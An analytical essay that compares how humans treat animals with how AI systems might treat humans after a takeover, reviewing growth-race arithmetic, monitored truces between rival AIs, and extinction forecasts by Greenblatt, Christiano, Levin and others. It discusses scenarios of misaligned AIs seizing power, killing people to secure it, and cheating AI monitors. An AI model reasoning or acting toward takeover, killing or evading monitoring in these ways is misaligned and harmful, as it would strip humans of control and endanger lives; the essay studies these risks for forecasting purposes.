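Rich countries can afford national parks. An AI with no rivals would be richer than any country and could leave humans alone while giving up very little. AI systems competing with one another might be unable to spare the resources, even if each had some regard for humans.

Suppose two AIs have industries of the same size S, and both industries double every T months. After t months, the first has grown to

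S × 2^(t/T)

The second pauses for d months to avoid harming humans and then grows at the same rate as before. After t months it has grown to

S × 2^((t − d)/T)

Dividing the second by the first gives the size of the AI that paused relative to its rival:

2^(−d/T)

The result does not depend on the time t, so the AI that paused never catches up while both keep doubling at the same rate. If T and d are both one month, it stays at half its rival's size. Without rivals, an AI that paused for a month would lose about one part in 66 billion of the space it could eventually reach.

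The loss depends heavily on how fast industry grows. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production currently doubles about every three years on average, and humanoid robot production every six months. The other growth rates in the table are Binder's estimates, described earlier, for an AI-run economy.

| Doubling time | Example | Relative size after a one-month pause | Relative size after a one-year pause |
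|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Robot production today | 98% | 79% |
| 1 year | Automated economy, present methods | 94% | 50% |
| 6 months | Humanoid robot production today | 89% | 25% |
| 1 month | Cheap solar power, slower estimate | 50% | 0.02% |
| 10 days | Cheap solar power, faster estimate | About 12% | About one part in 100 billion |

If growth is very fast, an AI without rivals gives up less by sparing humans, because moving industry into space takes less time. An AI with rivals, however, loses more from each day of delay. A month's pause would be a nuisance to it at today's growth rates, but close to surrender at the fastest ones.

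A pause by one AI might not save anyone. If its rivals kept building, their waste heat would still make the planet uninhabitable. An AI that cared slightly about humans could therefore lose half its relative strength without saving them. It would have a better chance of protecting people in sealed shelters, which it could do without stopping its own growth, provided no rival wanted the land under the shelters.

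All of this assumes that the AIs have different goals. Copies of one model with the same values might have nothing to race about.

### War, poverty and wildlife

War can lead people to treat animals worse. Before Mozambique's civil war (1977–1992), Gorongosa National Park had roughly 2,500 elephants and some of the densest wildlife in Africa. Soldiers shot the elephants for ivory, which they traded for weapons and supplies, and killed the buffalo and zebras for food. More than 90% of the park's large mammals died. A count in 2000 found fewer than 250 elephants.

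Mozambicans still cared about elephants in 1977, but a commander who left the ivory alone would have had fewer weapons than an enemy who took it, and hungry soldiers had no other meat. Hunters kept killing animals after the peace agreement because many people nearby were still very poor and the park had almost no rangers. The herds started to recover properly only after outside funding for protection began in 2004.

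Poverty can do similar damage without a war. When the Soviet Union collapsed, rural incomes in Kazakhstan fell and there was little money for patrols. Poachers killed saiga, a kind of antelope, for their meat and horns, and within about fifteen years the population had fallen by more than 95%. It has since recovered to well over a million, partly because the government can now afford rangers.

Poor people stop needing to poach when they get richer, so economic growth tends to help the animals. But rivals in a war want more weapons no matter how many they have, because they measure their strength against each other. AI systems competing with each other would be more like those rivals, and could believe they had nothing to spare for humans even when they were far richer than humanity has ever been.

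War sometimes benefits animals. Since 1953, North and South Korea have kept people out of the strip of land between them, and rare cranes spend the winter there. Humans might similarly survive on land that two rival AIs both stayed out of to avoid conflict, though it would be a matter of luck whether that land included farmland.

### Christiano's ranking

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster would barely increase the total resources of AI systems, but it could give one of them a much larger share. AIs at war might therefore build too fast for people to survive, or seize what people need to live.

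He lists two other causes without ranking them. Weak AI systems might kill many people during a takeover, either by carrying out threats or because they could not otherwise be sure that humans were harmless. An AI might also have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as impatience or a dislike of people. He considers pure indifference, in which an AI kills people for resources because it doesn't care about them at all, less likely than any of these. He puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, though he says he has not thought about the question very much.

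Most wildlife loss comes from people who wanted land and had nothing against the animals living on it. Little of it comes from fear of a species. Christiano expects indifference to matter less for humans, because an AI without rivals would need only slight regard for them to spare them. Threat and rivalry could outweigh that regard, so they rank higher among the reasons an AI might harm humans, nearly the reverse of the order for animals.

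Greenblatt seems to rank the causes differently in the Redwood Research notes. He gives industrial expansion a 15% chance of causing human extinction after a takeover. If it doesn't, he gives the takeover a 5% chance of causing extinction. But he thinks one way expansion could kill everyone is through a race between AIs that fail to coordinate, which Christiano would count as conflict. Their disagreement may therefore be more about terminology than about what would happen.

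Soares suspects that a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage and have no rivals left to race, so he does not expect long fights over resources. If he is right, the leading cause of human death in Christiano's account mostly disappears, and human survival depends on whether that AI has any regard for people.

### Truces between rivals

AIs in a race could agree to spare humans. If they all paused for the same month, none would fall behind, and each would lose only the tiny amount that an AI without rivals would lose by pausing. Even an AI that didn't care about humans might join in exchange for something it wanted.

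Rival powers have agreed to protect animals before. In 1973, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement with Canada, Denmark and Norway to protect polar bears. The agreement worked fairly well, partly because no country's security depended on hunting them. Whales were more valuable, and in the decades after the Second World War, Soviet fleets killed nearly 180,000 whales that they did not report, even though the Soviet Union belonged to the international body that set limits on whaling.

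An agreement to spare humans would therefore need some way to catch cheats. Mohseni models a population of AIs in which some leave humans a share of their resources and others leave nothing. Those that leave nothing grow faster, so they spread unless their average penalty at least equals the share the others give up. Suppose monitors catch half the cheats and take a fifth of their resources. The average penalty is then 10%, which is enough if humans receive 5% but too little if they receive 20%.

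The monitors may also be AIs from the same population. If so, monitoring gets weaker as cheats become more common, because some of the monitors are cheats themselves. In the example where humans receive 5%, the agreement survives as long as fewer than half the AIs are cheating, but beyond that point the cheats take over.

If sparing humans took only a billionth of an AI's resources, almost any penalty would be enough to make it keep an agreement to spare them. But if the agreement required a one-month pause in growth while industry was doubling every month, an AI that secretly ignored the pause would end up twice as large as the others. The agreement would be hardest to enforce when humans most needed it. Factories that double in a month are difficult to hide, though, certainly more so than a whaling ship in the Southern Ocean.

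### Humans as allies

Rivalry between AI systems could also make humans useful to them. Greenblatt notes that an AI might spare people during a takeover to keep human allies for a while. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that rival superintelligences would restrain one another even if none of them cared about humans. If one took everything its people produced, those people would move to the territory of another that took less. A patient AI would therefore take only part of their output, so that people stayed and kept producing.

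Thompson's condition for this is

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets by taking everything at once, s is what it gets in each later period after people have left, and T is what it gets in each period by taking only part. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values the next period compared with this one. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the AI takes only part if δ is at least 0.5, and otherwise takes everything at once. Thompson accepts that the protection also fails if the AIs collude or people have no way to leave.

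An AI fighting for its survival might well be that impatient. People must also produce something the AIs want, and Mohseni shows that competition for human partners can raise humans' share only up to the value they add. Once AIs can do everything themselves, that value is zero, and they would gain nothing from feeding refugees.

Humans might instead reward the AIs that helped them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing families of AI systems that sometimes fail and need people to restore them. Helping humans slows a family's growth, and if the benefits go to every family equally, the selfish ones win. Helpful families can survive if people can tell which ones helped and restore those first. This fails when AIs can restore themselves, or when too few people check which ones helped. People would therefore have the most influence over rival AIs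 before a takeover and during its early stages, while the AIs still needed them.

Allying with one AI system in a war against another would also be dangerous for humans. About eight million horses died in the First World War because both sides found them useful, though neither side was hostile to them.

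## Which differences change the prediction most

Millions of horses died in the First World War, even though they were useful and many of the soldiers who worked with them were fond of them. Some protections matter much less than others, and the same is probably true of the differences between the situation of animals under humans and that of humans under AI.

One way to rank the differences is to remove one at a time, leaving the others in place, and ask whether humans would fare better or worse after an AI takeover. For example, humans need breathable air, as animals do, but AI systems do not. If AI systems needed it too, they could still take people's farmland, but they could not let the planet get too hot for anything that breathes. Humans would be more likely to survive, but they would be no freer.

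| Suppose that | Survival | Numbers | Welfare | Freedom | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems responded to faces and babies as people do (kinship and charisma) | Slightly better | Little change | Little change | Little change | These feelings have kept a few species in small reserves but have not helped pigs |
| AI systems grew attached to individuals as pet owners do (attachment) | Slightly better | Little change | Much better for those individuals | Slightly worse | Owners look after the animals they know, and also run their lives |
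| Nobody had trained AI systems to care about people (learned regard) | Much worse | Much worse | Worse | Worse | Training is the likeliest source of any regard |
| AI systems always needed human labour (usefulness) | Better | Much better | Much worse | Much worse | People breed and confine the animals they use |
| AI systems needed air and a mild climate (shared habitat) | Better | Slightly better | Slightly better | Little change | An unlivable planet would harm the AI too, but it could still take the land |
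| AI industry could never leave Earth (cost) | Much worse | Much worse | Worse | Worse | Sparing humans would permanently tie up a large share of the AI's land |
| Humans were as harmless as gorillas (threat) | Better | Better | Little change | Better | An AI would not need to kill or guard people to keep its power |
| AI systems grew no faster than rival countries do (rivalry) | Better | Better | Slightly better | Little change | A month's pause would hardly set any of them back |

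These entries are judgements, and other people could reasonably change several of them. The two rows that most affect whether humans would fare worse on survival both describe advantages that humans have over animals. AI may be trained to care about humans, whereas nobody trained humans to care about gorillas. AI may also be able to move its operations into space, which people cannot do with their farms. The case that AI would treat humans worse than humans treat animals therefore depends heavily on whether those two advantages are real.

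Kinship changes the prediction less than most of the other differences, although it is one of the first people think of. Humans' kinship with animals has done little for most of them, and training could give an AI regard for humans without kinship.

### Greenblatt's chain of estimates

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 estimates in the Redwood Research notes provide numbers for trying the same method. They all assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them, without their informed consent, into someone extremely different. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

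He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at around 20%. The chance that a motive exists and works is therefore

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or roughly 70%. He then makes two small adjustments. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for humans, which would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the failure rate to 15%. Some AIs might also not want rapid industrial growth. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

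If expansion does not wipe out humanity, he still expects AIs to kill about 25% of people on average while taking over or securing power afterwards, with a 5% chance of extinction. He also gives an 8% chance that AIs would want to kill many people or change them beyond recognition, and a 4% chance that this would end humanity. Altogether, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

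Removing one cause at a time shows roughly how much each contributes. The table treats the causes as independent. It uses Greenblatt's estimate that expansion would kill about 30% of people on average, and counts the 8% chance of many deaths as 8% of people dying.

| Cause removed | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 52% |
| Industrial expansion | 9% | 31% |
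| Killing to take or keep power | 18% | 36% |
| An active wish to kill or change people | 19% | 48% |

Industrial expansion is by far the largest cause of extinction in these estimates. Killing for power accounts for almost as many deaths but is more likely to leave survivors. A forecast of whether humanity survives should therefore focus on regard and what sparing humans would require, while a forecast of how many people die should give threat nearly as much weight.

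The strength of the AI's motive to keep humans alive also matters. Greenblatt thinks an extremely weak motive could stop industrial expansion from killing people but would do little about the other two causes. An AI might give up a billionth of its resources for humans and still kill half of them if it thought humans might take back power.

### If the motive is probably missing

A reader who commented on the notes accepted the basic argument but put the chance that AI systems would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. Combining that estimate with Greenblatt's failure rate lowers the chance that a motive exists and works from about 70% to 8–12%.

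The effect on extinction depends on how one extends Greenblatt's reasoning. In his estimates, expansion causes extinction in about half the cases where no motive works. If that proportion stayed the same, the critic's figures would imply about a 50% chance of extinction from expansion alone. But Greenblatt also says that AIs with no motive to spare humans would kill them all, and his 15% chance of extinction from expansion equals his 15% chance that no motive exists. If those two chances stayed equal, the critic's figures would imply an 85–90% chance of extinction, so changing this one input would be enough to change the forecast from probable survival to probable extinction.

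The critic gives only about a 1% chance that AIs would care about humans because of their training, because a takeover would be evidence that the training had failed. If developers had managed to make an AI care about humans in a way that survived its becoming a superintelligence, their other alignment work would probably have succeeded too, and there would have been no takeover. If AIs do take over, the critic expects any regard they have for humans to be the kind that simulated people could satisfy by constantly praising the AI.

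This is a good reason to expect an AI that has taken over to have less regard for humans than AI systems generally do, but 1% seems too low. Training can go badly wrong in one respect and reasonably well in another, just as many embezzlers are kind to their colleagues. In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt argues that a small preference for respecting the wishes of existing minds could well arise by default, even if developers made no serious effort at alignment beyond what was good for business.

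His later figures are less hopeful about regard than the 85% might suggest. In the same discussion, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that payment from elsewhere would give them reason to do so, provided that they cared about such deals and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

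1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 0.84

which is close to his original 85%. Greenblatt agrees that they are correlated, so the true figure on his assumptions should be lower.

Removing payment from elsewhere lowers the prediction much more than removing regard. Assuming a 20% failure rate, the chance of a working motive is 67% with both sources, 60% without regard, and 28% without payment. The critic also puts more weight on payment than on regard, giving 5–10% to deals with aliens and another 1% to deals with humans in other branches of the universe who solved alignment.

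Gorillas benefit from something similar on a small scale, since foreign tourists and donors pay for much of their protection, and Rwanda would have less reason to keep the park without that money. But those tourists and donors are known to exist. A 75% chance of payment from civilisations that nobody has detected is hard to defend, since it requires that they exist, that they care about species like ours, and that an AI believes they will pay. If such payment is doubtful, learned regard is the main reason to expect a motive, and the starting estimate should be much closer to 35% than to 85%.

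### If the motive fails more often

Let m be the chance that an AI has a small motive to spare humans, and f the chance that the motive fails. The chance that it works is

m × (1 − f)

| Chance that the motive exists | Fails 5% of the time | Fails 20% | Fails 50% | Fails 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 81% | 68% | 43% | 17% |
| 50% | 48% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 12.5% (the critic's midpoint) | 12% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

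The failure rate changes the prediction much more under optimistic assumptions than under pessimistic ones. With the critic's figures, even a motive that never failed would save humans only one time in eight. With Greenblatt's figures, the failure rate would have to reach 88% before the chance of saving humans fell to 10%.

Greenblatt's 20% is best read as an average over very different situations. Nearly every small motive might fail if AI industries doubled every month and rivals could not agree to pause, while a single patient AI with no rivals might act on its motive almost every time.

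One participant in the discussion thinks small motives usually fail, the opposite of Greenblatt's default assumption. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples, unless they want some variety. Likewise, an AI that slightly valued a living Earth might choose the extra galaxy it could gain by not waiting, because a galaxy is worth a great deal even if it is only a billionth of what the AI could reach.

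Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources, however much else it could do with that share. People often care in this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people, who mainly want as much good in the universe as possible, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

This answers the objection to the failure rate, but it makes the 85% harder to reach. Under Greenblatt's definition, an AI has a small motive only if it prefers a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them and also limits what it will do to existing people to get more resources. This combination is more specific than the preference alone, and probably rarer. The peach buyer and Greenblatt could agree about every AI's behaviour and still give different values for m and f.

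Levin, who forecasts a much higher death toll after a takeover, also questions the assumption in most of these calculations that an AI weighs its resources sensibly. Levin thinks that when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona, and that a significant share of future failures could be similar. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if it gained nothing. This would raise the failure rate, and no estimate of what sparing humans requires could account for it. But a very disturbed AI should also find it harder to take over the world and keep control of it.

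### The rival forecasts

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From this he gets an average death toll of around 89% after a takeover. The arithmetic seems to leave out the 63%. If half of people die on average in the middle group, the result is

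(29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89

In that case, a takeover in which hardly anyone died would not count as a takeover. If such takeovers made up 20 of the 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 33/57, or 58%, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate. Much of the gap between the two estimates may come from which futures each includes.

Levin and Greenblatt disagree about the middle of the range. Levin argues that societies withstand attacks fairly well until their defences fail, and then lose people very quickly. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths down until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. This makes an all-or-nothing outcome more likely, although many defeated populations have survived because the victors stopped killing.

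The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. In a May 2026 discussion under Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the human species has a more than 50% chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps 80% or more. He estimates that all of current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so a tiny fraction of AIs would only need to care a tiny amount for the species to survive.

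MacAskill also thinks that in most such scenarios people would feel fairly comfortable about losing power. His percentage may therefore cover gentler futures than Greenblatt's, in which AIs seize power. His percentage also concerns only survival, and the motives he lists for keeping people alive include nostalgia, keeping promises to human allies, and a wish to experiment on people.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat survival as a remote possibility. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another essay accompanying their book, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", but give no number. They say their book's title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The chance that a doctor might conceivably save the friend is no reason to drink it.

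All of these forecasts are judgements. No AI has ever had decisive power over people it has defeated, so nobody has measured how often one would spare them. Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who give probabilities of doom are "just giving you their gut feeling". Writing the steps down still makes it easier to find where two people disagree. Here they disagree mostly about the first step, whether the AI has any motive to spare humans.

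Greenblatt and Levin agree that the answer shouldn't change what most people do. Greenblatt says this would hold even if the chance of extinction after a takeover were 90% rather than 10%, because humans would lose control of their future either way.

### How the differences combine

Changing one factor at a time can hide the importance of a protection that has a backup. If a house has two smoke alarms, removing either one leaves it about as safe, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both could be fatal. Kinship and learned regard back each other up in a similar way. If training gives AI systems regard for humans, it hardly matters that they never evolved a soft spot for babies, but if training fails, the missing instinct could be decisive, because even a weak response to a crying child would give some protection.

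The share of its resources an AI would have to give up to spare humans matters mainly when the AI cares almost nothing about them or is racing against rivals. An AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources for humans would spare them whether that took a billionth or a millionth, unless a race made the required share far larger.

The danger from humans also matters less as an AI becomes stronger. Christiano, in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. If so, humans would threaten an AI mainly during its takeover and shortly afterwards. An AI that got through that period without killing many people would have little reason to start killing them later.

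Humans' usefulness to an AI mainly affects how well they would live. A permanent need for human workers would keep people numerous, but humanity could also survive, without anyone having to work, if the AI cared about people even a little. Needing workers would also give the AI a reason to control their lives. The people it needed might live like valued farm dogs if it cared about them, or like broiler chickens if it did not.

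An AI's regard for humans improves their chances of survival more reliably than their welfare or freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares, in an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website about whether AIs would care a little, imagine an AI that gives people a small habitable world and grants all their wishes, including the spiteful ones. Another keeps people apart so that they cannot kill one another, but lets most of them ruin their lives with badly chosen wishes. A third decides that all animals count almost equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. The examples are deliberately strange, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict any of them. But the first two would count as successes in Greenblatt's 70%, as long as enough people stayed alive.

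### Animals that nobody likes

The strongest objection to ranking regard first is that most animal species survive without it. Hardly anyone feels affection for beetles, moles or deep-sea fish, yet most of their species still exist. If indifference usually led to extinction, far more species would have died out. Humans might therefore survive under an AI that had no feelings about them.

The usual reply is that these animals survive where humans have not yet needed the land. Much of the world's unfarmed land is too dry, cold or steep to farm, and the deep sea is even harder to use. Animals in those places survived without human affection to protect them because nobody had tried to take their habitat.

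The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, lived on land that people wanted. Farmers took over the fertile lowlands and river valleys where it grazed across Europe and Asia, and hunters killed it for meat. The kings of Poland protected one of the last herds, but the last known aurochs died in 1627. People now keep about 1.5 billion of its domesticated descendants because they are useful.

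Humans could be in the aurochs' position under an AI that was growing quickly on Earth. People live near ports, power lines and fresh water, and an AI would probably start with the factories already there. Waste heat from its industry could make the rest of the planet unlivable. Beetles survive farming in the hedges, woods and mountains that farmers leave, but humans on an overheated planet would have no refuge except sealed shelters.

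The objection is much stronger against an AI that moves into space early. People might then survive on Earth because the AI had better resources elsewhere, just as marmots survive in cold mountain valleys because farmers have better land. But the AI would have to leave Earth alone permanently, and it might come back for the last few resources once it had used the easier ones, as people now drill for oil in seas that their grandparents could not reach.

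The objection and the reply each seem right, but about different periods. Most species have survived human indifference so far because humans have not expanded far enough to use everything. After nine or ten more doublings of energy use, an AI economy could make large parts of Earth too hot for humans. At the growth rates estimated earlier, that could take from a few months to about twenty years. Whether humans could survive without AI systems' regard therefore depends largely on whether AI industry leaves Earth before then.

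### What past extinctions can settle

Forecasters often start with the average for a reference class, a set of similar past events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI. He gives the most weight to the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those already there.

Around half of megafauna species (the largest land animals) died out in the few tens of thousands of years after humans reached them. Among large and medium-sized mammals together, 34% of species died out. Freitas-Groff also projects, from the current status of threatened species, that about 16% of all mammal species could be extinct within a century.

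He then adjusts for the fact that humans are exceptional. Other great apes are intelligent too, but as far as he knows they have not driven any species to extinction. Spreading the megafauna losses over eight species of great ape gives about 6% for each, and spreading them over 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. After combining this with other reference classes, including asteroids, earlier inventions and product recalls, he puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six.

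The adjustment makes sense for his question, which includes the possibility that AI never gains much power, but not after a takeover. Chimpanzees never controlled what happened to other species, so they provide no evidence about what a species does with decisive power. Without the adjustment, the range is roughly 16% to 50%, which happens to include Greenblatt's 25%.

It is unclear where humans belong in that range. Most adult humans weigh more than 44 kilograms, which biologists often use as the approximate lower limit for megafauna, and humans breed slowly, as the extinct megafauna did. But people hunted many of those animals for food, and a changing climate may have killed some of them. Humans are also far more numerous and widespread than any of the species that disappeared. Freitas-Groff argues that the exact cause matters less because disease, predation and over-harvesting are all cases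 of a species expanding and using its surroundings without regard for other species. That argument is reasonable for an AI that needs the land, but much weaker for one that has gone into space.

Human coups are a more reassuring comparison. Greenblatt found it moderately persuasive that people who seize control of a country usually kill only a small share of its population. Others objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that a regime funded by mining needs few citizens, and another participant replied that even such a regime has to worry about sanctions if it massacres them. Much of the restraint in coups therefore comes from needing citizens and fearing outsiders, and an AI that had taken over the whole world might have neither reason.

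Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps responding with a different comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that it still helps to see which comparisons a forecast depends on. By his figures, people who rely more on the history of humans and animals should be more worried about AI. His estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI would control, 5% to 60%, are also much higher than his estimates of extinction. The record with wildlife is similar, since animals have lost land and numbers much faster than species have gone extinct.

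The main weakness of the animal record is that every case involves the same powerful species, humans. Thousands of species have had to live with humans, and their varied fates are good evidence of how size, habitat and usefulness affect a species' chances. But because these cases all involve one kind of mind in power, studying more of them would not show whether AI systems will have more or less regard for humans than humans had for animals such as ground sloths.
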